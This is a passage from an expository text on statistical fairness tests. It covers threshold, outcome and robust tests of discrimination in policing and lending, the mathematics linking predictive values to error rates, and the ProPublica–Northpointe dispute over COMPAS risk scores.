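| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers differed by only 3 points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers was about twice that for Black drivers. The hit rate for Asian drivers was 6 points lower than for white drivers, but their thresholds were about the same. The gap in hit rates, which are PPVs, was thus a poor guide to the gap in thresholds. In 42 of the 100 departments, the benchmark and outcome tests pointed in opposite directions for Black drivers. The estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

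In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of stopped Black drivers and 2% of stopped white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, the lower hit rate for white drivers suggests discrimination against them. The threshold test implies the reverse, because its estimated thresholds for a search are a 6% probability of contraband for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In the fitted model, a larger share of Black drivers have a high probability of carrying contraband, which raises their hit rate. Simoiu and colleagues think this is plausible because the share of stops that led to a search for contraband in plain view was three times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers. They admit that it is hard to know which test is right.

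As a check, they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, and the estimated thresholds hardly differed between days or seasons, as expected. When they counted only searches for probable cause, leaving out those that a driver's probation status might explain, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 8% for Black drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers. But the data don't record which offence an officer suspected. If officers reasonably use a lower threshold for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often with Black drivers, the thresholds would differ for a reason other than race.

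Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, raise a more basic problem with the threshold test, which Goel helped devise. They say that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, give an example. Some researchers run the threshold test separately on stops in daylight and stops after dark, when officers find it harder to see a person's race, and compare the two. Yuan and Ye did this with 146,491 New York pedestrian stops, all at times of day that are light in some seasons and dark in others. A group's distribution of risk should not change much at sunset, but the test gave very different distributions for day and night.

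To solve this, Yuan and Ye fit one distribution for both and require that each group's threshold after dark be no higher than in daylight. In simulations, this version detected more of the biased precincts, but its threshold estimates were less accurate. They generated the simulated data to satisfy both added assumptions, so the better detection is not strong evidence that the method would work as well on real stops.

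### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's alternative combines the benchmark and outcome tests, without estimating thresholds, and counts a result as discrimination only when both tests indicate it. In lending, this means that a group is accepted less often but repays more often when accepted. In policing, it means that police search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches.

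They prove that this conclusion holds if one group's share of the people at each risk level either never falls or never rises as risk increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Groups A and B have it, because A's share of the people in each band rises from 33% at a score of 0.1 to 40%, 50% and 80% at higher scores.

Gaebler and Goel (2024) give the proof in the preprint of the same paper. Under the assumption, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of its people above any common cut-off, and those people have a higher average risk. Suppose a lender sets a cut-off for group 1 that is no higher than group 0's. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the lender accepts it at least as often as group 0, and a lower cut-off for group 1 only raises its acceptance rate, so the benchmark test shows no discrimination against it. If group 1 has the lower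 base rate, its borrowers repay no more often than group 0's, and a lower cut-off only reduces their repayment rate, so the outcome test shows no discrimination against it. At least one of the tests is therefore always right, although an auditor cannot tell which. When both tests show discrimination against group 1, its cut-off must be higher than group 0's.

The lender accepts group A more often than group B, and A's accepted borrowers also repay more often, so the two tests give conflicting results. The robust test, which combines them, is therefore inconclusive, which is correct because the lender used a single cut-off. Group C, with 30 people at 0.9 and 70 at 0.1, does not satisfy the test's assumption when compared with A. The lender accepts C half as often as A, and C's accepted borrowers repay 90% of the time, compared with 80% for A. An auditor using the robust test would wrongly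 conclude that C faced a higher cut-off. The test would also fail in Simoiu and colleagues' second world, where officers find it easier to tell guilty and innocent blue drivers apart.

The test's reliability therefore depends on whether one group is much easier to judge than the other. Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption using estimated risks for online borrowers, defendants scored by COMPAS, pedestrians stopped by police and law school applicants, and it held approximately in all four cases. These estimates are imperfect, partly because repayment, for example, was observed only for people who received loans. They also simulated decisions with many different pairs of thresholds. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it nearly always identified the group discriminated against, while the ordinary outcome test often identified the favoured group. The robust test was often inconclusive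 when base rates differed widely, as they did for law school applicants.

Gaebler and Goel then applied their test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research. They couldn't check their assumption in these data, because officers recorded many details only when they conducted a search. The California results are good evidence of a double standard if officers could judge the risk of each group about equally well, and weaker evidence otherwise.

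Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Papers with no author from a top-25 institution were accepted at a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same reviewer scores. Rejected submissions remain public, so they could follow both accepted and rejected papers, which is rarely possible in lending or policing. In 27 comparisons of later citations, novelty and other outcomes, they found no reliable sign that the disadvantaged groups faced a higher bar, but this inconclusive result does not show that the decisions were fair.

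But the gap in acceptance was 3.4 points among papers that had already been posted publicly, whose authors the conference's area chairs could identify, and 0.2 points among the rest. The chairs may have used prestige as a clue to quality. If they did so accurately, papers at the margin would turn out equally well in both groups and an outcome test would show no difference, even though the conference hides authors' names to prevent chairs from using prestige this way.

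When researchers have detailed records of each person, they can compare people with the same estimated risk, which avoids averaging over everyone above the cut-off. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, did this for 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. They used the earlier half of the period to model the risk that a person was carrying a weapon, then applied the model to the later half. Police frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than white pedestrians with the same estimated risk, compared with a gap of 13 to 14 points before adjusting for risk.

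The comparison depends on the risk estimates, which come only from people the police frisked and leave out anything officers noticed but didn't write down. Jung and colleagues calculated that large gaps would remain even if the estimates were wrong by an average of half the base rate, which was 1.7%.

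## How base rates tie predictive values to selection and error rates

If a classifier has the same PPV and the same NPV in two groups with different base rates, its designer cannot also choose the selection rates or error rates, because each group's base rate, PPV and NPV determine every other percentage in its four-cell table.

### Three numbers determine the table

As before, b is a group's base rate. Write s for its selection rate and q for its false omission rate, 1 − NPV. Everyone who has the outcome is either among the people predicted positive, of whom a share PPV have it, or among the people predicted negative, of whom a share q have it. So:

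b = s × PPV + (1 − s) × q

The base rate is therefore an average of PPV and q, weighted by the selection rate. Rearranging gives the selection rate:

s = (b − q) / (PPV − q)

This works whenever PPV and q differ. If they are the same, the predictions carry no information and any selection rate is possible.

The error rates follow from the selection rate. True positives are a share s × PPV of the group, and everyone with the outcome is a share b, so the true positive rate is the first divided by the second. False positives are a share s × (1 − PPV), and people without the outcome are a share 1 − b. Substituting for s:

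TPR = PPV × (b − q) / (b × (PPV − q))

FPR = (1 − PPV) × (b − q) / ((1 − b) × (PPV − q))

If a classifier has a PPV and an NPV of 80% in two groups of 600 people each, q is 20% in both. The group with a base rate of 50% has a selection rate of 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The group with a base rate of 30% has a selection rate of 0.1 / 0.6, or 16.7%.

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
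|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 83.3% | 95.2% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 30% | 80 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 16.7% | 44.4% | 4.8% |

Suppose both predictive values are 80% in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. If a positive prediction brings a loan, 80% of the people who would repay get one in the 50% group, but only 44% do in the 30% group. If it brings detention, the 50% group is worse off, since 20% of its harmless members are jailed, compared with 4.8% in the 30% group. Holding both error rates at 20% instead lowers PPV by 17 points when the base rate falls from 50% to 30%, while holding both predictive values at 80% lowers the true positive rate by 36 points.

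### The group with the higher base rate

If the classifier makes both false positives and false negatives, and its positive predictions are right more often than chance, the group with the higher base rate b has the higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. The selection rate rises linearly with b. The true positive rate equals PPV / (PPV − q) × (1 − q/b), where q is 1 − NPV, and rises with b unless q is zero. The false positive rate rises with b unless PPV is 100%.

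The gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates divided by PPV − q, where q is 1 − NPV. This divisor is 1 for a perfect classifier, which selects each group at its base rate. It is smaller for any other classifier, so selection rates differ by more than base rates do, and the gap widens as predictive values fall. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the selection gap is 25 percentage points when both predictive values are 90%, 33 points when both are 80%, and 67 points when PPV is 55% and NPV is 75%.

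Equal predictive values are also not possible at every level. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of PPV and q, so the common PPV must exceed the highest base rate and q must be below the lowest. Groups with base rates of 50% and 30% need a PPV above 50% and an NPV above 70%. A group with a base rate of 10% could not join the three in the table because its NPV would be too high. Predicting negative for all its members gives an NPV of 90%, and removing riskier members from the negatives raises it further. When PPV and q are close to their limits, selection rates become extreme, as in the earlier rule that accepts 99% of one group and 1% of the other.

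### Chouldechova's formula

Dividing the false positive rate by the true positive rate cancels the selection rate and removes NPV altogether. What remains is the formula that Chouldechova uses:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, strictly between 0 and 1, only the first factor must differ, so their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both match.

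A PPV of 80% means that the odds of having the outcome are 4 to 1 among the people predicted positive. To reach that PPV, a positive prediction has to multiply the odds by 4 in a group that starts at even odds (a 50% base rate), and by 9.3 in a group that starts at 3 to 7 (a 30% base rate). A positive prediction must therefore be stronger evidence in the group with the lower base rate, so the classifier has to be stricter there and misses more of the people who have the outcome.

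Equal PPV alone still allows one error rate to match across groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a good enough score could give both groups a PPV of 80% and a true positive rate of 80%, with false positive rates of 20% and 8.6%. If NPV is also equal, the true and false positive rates both rise with the base rate, so neither the false negative rate nor the false positive rate can match across the groups unless it is zero.

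### Exceptions

When base rates are equal, equal predictive values give every group the same confusion table, and therefore equal error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, a classifier that has equal error rates and makes some positive predictions can also have equal PPV in only two cases. Either it has no true positives, so PPV is 0% in every group, or it has no false positives, so PPV is 100% in every group.

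The case without false positives is quite realistic. Suppose a blood marker occurs only in sick people, and 40% of them have it. A test for the marker flags 120 people in a group of 600 with 300 sick people, and 72 in a group of 600 with 180 sick people. In both groups, everyone flagged is sick, the false positive rate is 0%, and the false negative rate is 60%. PPV and error rates are therefore equal even though the base rates differ.

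The test's NPV is 62.5% in the first group and 79.5% in the second, so its predictive values are not equal across groups. By the same reasoning as for PPV, a classifier can have both equal error rates and equal NPV only if it has no false negatives or no true negatives. A classifier with equal error rates, PPV and NPV must therefore meet one of these two conditions and one of the two for PPV. A classifier with no false positives and no false negatives is perfect, and one with no true positives and no true negatives is wrong about everyone. The other two combinations would require a group in which everybody has the outcome or nobody does.

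When base rates differ, sufficiency and separation are compatible only for a classifier that is always right or always wrong, and an always-wrong classifier becomes perfect when its labels are swapped. *Classification* states the conflict under the assumption that every combination of group, outcome and prediction occurs, which rules out both kinds of classifier. Matsui Smola and Smola drop this assumption and extend the result to scores with many values. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for scores. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated within groups cannot have the same average in every group both for people with the outcome and for people without it.

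### How much a tolerance helps

Few people would object to a one-point gap in error rates between groups. If PPV and NPV are equal to each other as well as across groups, the error-rate formulas give the approximate level they must reach to keep both error-rate gaps within a given tolerance. The table lists these levels.

| Base rates | Error rates within 10 points | Error rates within 5 points |
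|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 72% | 82% |
| 51% and 39% | 86% | 92% |
| 50% and 30% | 93% | 96% |

An ordinary classifier can come close to meeting both requirements when the groups' base rates differ by 5 percentage points, but only an excellent one can when they differ by 20.

Allowing small differences in predictive values as well as error rates makes the requirements easier to meet. With base rates of 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, a classifier could have true positive rates of 90% and 85% and false positive rates of 12% and 7%. Its PPVs would be 88% and 84% and its NPVs 90% and 94%. Every gap is within about 5 points, but this still takes a classifier that is right about 90% of the time. A less accurate classifier might have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in the first group, giving a PPV of 80%. If the second group's error rates are within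 5 points of these, the PPV there can be at most 71%.

Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, prove more generally that if sufficiency and separation both hold to within a small tolerance, and no base rate or selection rate is close to 0% or 100%, then either the classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate result, but they measured performance by a combined quantity that can be almost perfect even when a classifier misses nearly everyone with the outcome. The newer theorem covers PPV, NPV and both error rates separately. Because its constants are unspecified, practitioners cannot use it to judge whether a tolerance of 5 points is a realistic target.

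Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound with explicit numbers for calibrated scores. They multiply the average distance between a person's score and their outcome, counted as 0 or 1, by the gap in base rates. The product cannot exceed a weighted average of the between-group gaps in mean score among people with the outcome and among people without it. If base rates differ by 20 points and each of those gaps is at most 5, the average distance can be at most 25 points. If base rates differ by 12 points, the limit rises to 42 points, while giving everyone a score of 0.5 would produce an average distance of 50. This constraint is milder than the one in the table because mean scores differ between groups by less than yes/no decisions do.

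Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They counted the combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate that two groups could have at each pair of base rates, in steps of one percentage point. When the groups had to match exactly on all three measures, they found 3,640 combinations, all at equal base rates. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points on each measure raised the count to 199,314. They also found many combinations with gaps of up to 5 points, as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they regard base rate differences of 10 to 15 points as common in practice.

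The count leaves out NPV and includes classifiers that nobody would want. For example, a classifier that flags 2% of people has a false positive rate close to 0% and a false negative rate close to 100% in most groups, so its error rates are usually similar across groups.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for groups of people to flag that would keep all three measures close, with 30% of the flags wrong. Some of their results:

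| Prediction task | Base rates | Shares flagged for which a suitable set exists |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, by sex | 21% and 24% | Any |
| Ukrainian mathematics exam, urban and rural | 28% and 40% | 5–90% |
| Travel time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, urban and rural | 9% and 27% | None |

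A gap measured in percentage points can mislead. On the language exam, the base rates differ by only 6 points, but boys' odds are 2.7 times girls' odds, and Chouldechova's formula depends on the odds. The diabetes result is less encouraging than it looks, because if about 70% of the flagged women have diabetes, they are less likely to have it than women in general, 90% of whom do. The search also used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, so it proves that a suitable set of people exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes might never find it.

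Classifiers that satisfy sufficiency exactly still differ in how far they are from separation. Raising either the common PPV or the common NPV while holding the other fixed shrinks the gaps in both error rates. Among classifiers with equal predictive values, Benger and Ligett look for the one closest to separation, and find that it is often about as accurate as the most accurate one. Gultchin and colleagues require neither condition to hold exactly and train models to reduce whichever violation is larger. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on four data sets, including COMPAS. They also suggest asking whether another tool of similar accuracy and calibration would have had less unequal error rates.

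### COMPAS in Broward County

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, which scores risk on a ten-point scale. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the scores that Broward County, Florida, used before trial in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years and counts a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a positive prediction.

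| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| NPV | 65.0% | 71.2% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to get a low one. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had neglected the base rates and should have compared predictive values, which were similar for both races and already appeared in ProPublica's own tables.

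Both sides reported correct numbers, and the formulas show how those numbers are related. For Black defendants, the odds of reoffending were 1.06, the ratio (1 − PPV) / PPV was 0.59, and the true positive rate was 0.72. Multiplying these gives a false positive rate of 0.45, which is what ProPublica found. For white defendants, the same calculation gives 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23. The selection formula also gives the observed selection rates of 58.8% for Black defendants and 34.8% for white defendants.

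PPV and the base rate determine only the ratio between the false positive rate and the true positive rate, so the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported could have been smaller with the same PPVs and base rates. If COMPAS had kept its PPVs but flagged 60% of reoffenders of each race, the false positive rates would have been 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, a gap of 10 points instead of 21. But the NPVs would have been 60% and 74%, so the NPV gap would have grown from 6 points to 14.

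If COMPAS's predictive values had been exactly equal across races, its error rates would have been more unequal. For all 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's table, PPV was 61% and NPV was 69%. If Black and white defendants had both had exactly those values, the formulas give false positive rates of 55% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 19% and 57%. This calculation doesn't show whether any rule based on COMPAS scores could produce those rates.

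ProPublica denied that it had neglected base rates, partly because it had calculated likelihood ratios, which are meant to measure a test's performance independently of the base rate. A higher-risk score multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but in its own data 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. Black defendants had a higher base rate, so those with higher scores were still more likely to reoffend despite the smaller multiplier. The PPVs would have been equal if the white ratio had been 1.63 times the Black ratio, but it was only 1.39 times.

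Northpointe also objected that counting "medium" scores as positive predictions inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica cited the company's user guide, according to which supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores, it found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get that label. Chouldechova found that error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs. She also noted that a high cut-off fits badly with estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm.

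Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates affect defendants by analysing a policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people with the same actual outcome, the average penalties of two groups then differ by the maximum penalty minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of a high-risk rating. If the maximum were a year in custody, the minimum were none, and a score of 5 or more counted as high risk, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Among people who would have reoffended, the difference would be 2.4 months.

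### Whether a six-point gap is parity

COMPAS comes close to meeting Chouldechova's standard, which requires only equal PPV. The PPV gap is 3.8 points, just within the 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points, so chance could explain it. The NPV gap is 6.1 points with a margin of 3.3, so chance is a poor explanation. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended.

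A tolerance of 5 points would allow the PPV gap but not the NPV gap, and a tolerance of 10 would allow both. The error rates differ by about 20 points, so they would fail under either tolerance. COMPAS was much closer to sufficiency than to separation, but it did not achieve equal predictive values. The deviation favoured Black defendants in the sense that they reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label. Removing it would have meant giving higher-risk labels to more Black defendants or fewer white ones.

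Three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, defended Northpointe on this point but said they did not endorse COMPAS itself. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants and reported the share who reoffended at each level.

| COMPAS level | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
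| High | 75% | 73% |

The gap is largest at the low level, which covers four scores. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom while Black defendants' were spread evenly, so some of the gap probably comes from pooling different scores under one label.

Flores and colleagues then predicted new arrests from the exact score, age and sex, and found that adding race made no significant difference. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. Their test differs slightly from sufficiency, which compares people with the same score without adjusting for age or sex. They also found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Even when a score ranks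 people equally well within each group, predictive values or error rates can still differ widely between groups.

ProPublica had run its regression in the opposite direction, predicting the score from race, age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues thought this was a mistake because reoffending comes after the score. But checking whether race predicts the score after controlling for the outcome is a way to test for separation, and checking whether race predicts the outcome after controlling for the score is a way to test for sufficiency. With unequal base rates and an imperfect score, at least one of these regressions should normally show a racial difference.

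The gap in positive predictive value was larger between the sexes than between the races. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with that rating. A judge who treated the label as equally reliable for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

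### Later reanalyses

The base rates in the Broward data, which researchers have used heavily since 2016, are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica could not follow defendants scored after 1 April 2014 for two full years, so it dropped those who had not reoffended, but it kept those who had. Removing these 998 extra reoffenders lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

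The mistake does not change the false positive rate, which uses only people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that it barely changes the false negative rate. It does change PPV and NPV, because both depend on the base rate. If the extra reoffenders were spread in equal proportion over both races and all scores, correcting the mistake would lower PPV to about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants, and raise NPV to about 73% and 78%, respectively. The gaps of 4 and 5 points would be close to the original ones. ProPublica's finding on error rates still holds after the correction, and so does Northpointe's claim of similar predictive values, but COMPAS's higher-risk labels were right only about half the time.

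*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) applied a longer list of criteria to COMPAS and also found that the two predictive values were similar for African-American and other defendants, while the error rates were not. For the violence score, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports false positive rates of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants.

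The same paper estimates the violence score's PPV for places where violent reoffending is rarer, and PPV falls as it did for the medical tests. In the Broward data, 17.3% of defendants committed a new violent offence by a broad definition, and the violence score's PPV was 47%. With the same likelihood ratio of 4.3, PPV would be 18% where 5% of defendants reoffend violently and 8% where 2% do. At 2%, a court would detain about 12 people for each offence it prevented, compared with about 2 in Broward. The calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same as violence gets rarer, but the medical evidence on changing error rates gives some reason to doubt this.

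Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the defence based on base rates. Using causal methods, they find racial bias in the Broward data and more bias in the predictions of models such as COMPAS, and they conclude that race causes higher scores rather than merely correlating with them. This is consistent with the formulas, which hold whatever produced the scores. They challenge the defence more directly by questioning the base rates themselves, since the 51% and 39% are arrest rates and nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes.

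## Equalising positive predictive value alone

One cut-off for everyone generally gives unequal PPVs, so a designer who wants them equal usually sets a different cut-off for each group. Raising a group's cut-off never lowers its PPV, because it removes the lowest-scoring people from those classified as positive. The designer can therefore raise the cut-off for the group with the lower PPV, lower it for the other group, or do both.

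People usually ask for equal PPV where false positives are especially harmful, as Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) note in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*.

### Two ways to close the gap

In the four-band example, the lender accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or more, which gives a PPV of 80% in group A and 70% in group B. To raise group B to 80%, it can accept all 10 applicants at 0.9 but only 5 of the 20 at 0.6, picked by lottery, so that 12 of the 15 repay. To lower group A to 70% instead, it can keep the 60 people it already accepts and add 15 of the 20 at 0.3, so that 52.5 of the 75 repay on average.

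| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | PPV in A | PPV in B | NPV in A | NPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 81.4% |
| Stricter for B | 60 | 15 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74.1% |
| More lenient for A | 75 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 86% | 81.4% |

Neither change helps group B, which has the lower base rate. The stricter rule halves the number of loans it gets, and the other change leaves that number the same while giving group A 15 more. Both changes widen the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 45. The gap in NPV grows from 1.4 points to 5.9 under the stricter rule and to 4.6 under the other change. The stricter rule lowers group B's NPV to 74.1% because the lender refuses 15 of its members who each have a 60% chance of repaying.

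Whether the lender does better with the stricter or the more lenient rule depends on how many applicants each group has. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 1 unit. The single cut-off earns 48 units, the stricter rule 45 and the more lenient rule 42, so the lender would choose the stricter rule for group B over the more lenient one. If group B had ten times as many applicants, the three rules would earn 156, 126 and 150 units, and the lender would do better to lower its standard for the small group than to turn away good borrowers from the large one.

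### The best rule for a given PPV

Baumann and colleagues work out which rule is best for the decision-maker when PPV must be equal. Write g for the gain from selecting someone who has the outcome and l for the loss from selecting someone who does not, both compared with not selecting them. If the decision-maker selects n people, the total gain is:

n × (g × PPV − l × (1 − PPV))

Once PPV is fixed, the average gain per person selected is fixed too. In the four-band example, each loan at a PPV of 80% earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units on average, so 15 loans to group B earn 9 units. If the number of loans is also fixed, every selection with that PPV is worth the same to the lender. If the number is not fixed and the average gain is positive, the lender gains most by selecting as many people as it can from each group at the target PPV.

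Theorem 3 in their paper gives the rule that achieves this:

- If the target PPV is above the group's base rate, select everyone whose probability of having the outcome is above a certain cut-off.
- If the target PPV is below the group's base rate, select everyone whose probability is below a certain cut-off.

The first case is the usual one. If we select people from the group in descending order of probability, the average probability of those selected, which is their PPV, falls steadily and reaches the base rate once everyone is selected. It passes the target before then. No selection larger than the one at that point can meet the target, because the top n people have the highest average of any n people, and beyond that point even their average is too low.

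In the second case, the target is below the base rate, and the same argument applies in reverse. If people are added in order from least to most promising, the average rises towards the base rate and reaches the target before everyone is included. Any larger selection would have an average above the target, so the largest selection that meets it consists of the least promising people, and the rule leaves out the most promising.

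Suppose the target PPV for group A is 50%, below its base rate of 56%. If the lender accepts all 100 applicants, PPV is 56%, and refusing the weakest would raise it. To lower it to 50%, the lender has to refuse strong applicants. If it turns away 15 of the 40 people who score 0.9, the remaining 85 repay 50% of the time, and everyone who scores 0.1 gets a loan.

The proof assumes large groups with people at every probability from 0 to 1. A score with only a few values needs a lottery at the cut-off, as in the example. The theorem also assumes a given target PPV. To find the best rule overall, the decision-maker calculates the total gain for each possible PPV and picks the PPV with the largest gain.

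### When the best applicants lose out

Baumann and colleagues show that a lender can have reason to choose a target below a group's base rate. They simulated three populations, each with two groups. A repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so without a fairness requirement the lender accepts everyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying.

| Population | Group | Base rate | PPV with one cut-off | Whom the lender accepts under equal PPV | Common PPV |
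|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58% | 65% | Above 27% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 63% | Above 33% | 64% |
| 2 | 0 | 39% | 51% | Above 44% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 63% | Above 8% | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 39% | 51% | Above 37% | 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 63% | Below 84% | 56% |

In the first population, the group with the slightly lower base rate has the higher PPV, so it gets the easier cut-off. In the second, which Baumann and colleagues think is more typical of practice, the group with the lower base rate also has the lower PPV, so it gets the harder cut-off. Calculated from the distributions they used, that group's acceptance rate falls from about 65% to 41%, while nearly everyone in the other group gets a loan.

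The third population differs from the second only in that group 1 is a tenth the size of group 0. A 44% cut-off for group 0 would now cost the lender too much, so it settles for a PPV of 56%. Because this is below group 1's base rate, the lender can reach it in group 1 only by refusing that group's best applicants. It refuses the 12% or so of group 1 whose chance of repaying is above 84%, and who would repay about 90% of the time on average, while lending to others in the group who will almost certainly default.

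Using an upper cut-off breaks what Baumann and colleagues call within-group fairness, under which no one is passed over in favour of a member of the same group with a lower estimated probability. In *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, a short 2023 version of the work, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz point out that people who have the outcome often have a stronger moral claim to the positive decision. The rule then achieves fairness between groups by reducing fairness inside one of them. The result assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the total gain and equal PPV. A lender could refuse to use an upper cut-off, but its gain would be smaller.

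### Three cost settings for COMPAS data

Baumann and colleagues also used ProPublica's data from Broward County. They trained their own model to predict reoffending, with 69% accuracy, and compared 'Caucasian' and 'non-Caucasian' defendants, whose base rates were 40% and 49%. A positive prediction means detention. Correct decisions count +1 in all three settings, which differ in how much each kind of mistake counts.

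| Weight of a wrongful detention | Weight of a missed reoffender | Single cut-off | PPV, Caucasian | PPV, non-Caucasian | Equal-PPV cut-off, Caucasian | Equal-PPV cut-off, non-Caucasian | Common PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 50% | 65% | 68% | 52% | 49% | 67% |
| −10 | −1 | 85% | 92% | 92% | 84% | 85% | 92% |
| −1 | −10 | 15% | 42% | 50% | 27% | 5% | 49% |

When wrongful detention is the worse mistake, the single cut-off is so high that PPV is already equal and the requirement changes almost nothing. When missing a reoffender is worse, the gap in PPV is 8 points, and closing it has a perverse effect. The court raises the cut-off for Caucasian defendants from 15% to 27%, releasing more of them, and lowers it for the others from 15% to 5%, detaining nearly all of them.

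When a positive prediction leads to detention, a high PPV protects a group because the court detains its members only on strong grounds. Non-Caucasian defendants had the higher PPV, so equalising it meant detaining more of them on weaker grounds. The common PPV of 49% equals their base rate, the lowest PPV possible when a court detains everyone above a risk cut-off. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-Caucasian group had been much smaller, the best rule would have been to release its highest-risk members.

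The change also made NPV unequal across the groups. With the single cut-off, about 89% of the people released in either group would not reoffend. With the two cut-offs, this was 82% for Caucasian defendants and 97% for the other group.

Equalising NPV alone works the same way with the two predictions swapped, and it can be just as lopsided. In the setting that penalises wrongful detention most heavily, the best rule has a cut-off of 98% for Caucasian defendants and 62% for the others. NPV is then 60% in both groups, but PPV is 99% for Caucasian defendants and 76% for the others.

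The same model therefore has equal PPVs under one set of costs and an 8-point gap under another. Baumann and colleagues take this as evidence against Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, since a tool that meets the requirement at one cut-off may fail it at the cut-off another court would choose. Their argument is a good objection to calling a score fair without saying how courts will use it.

### When ordinary cut-offs are enough

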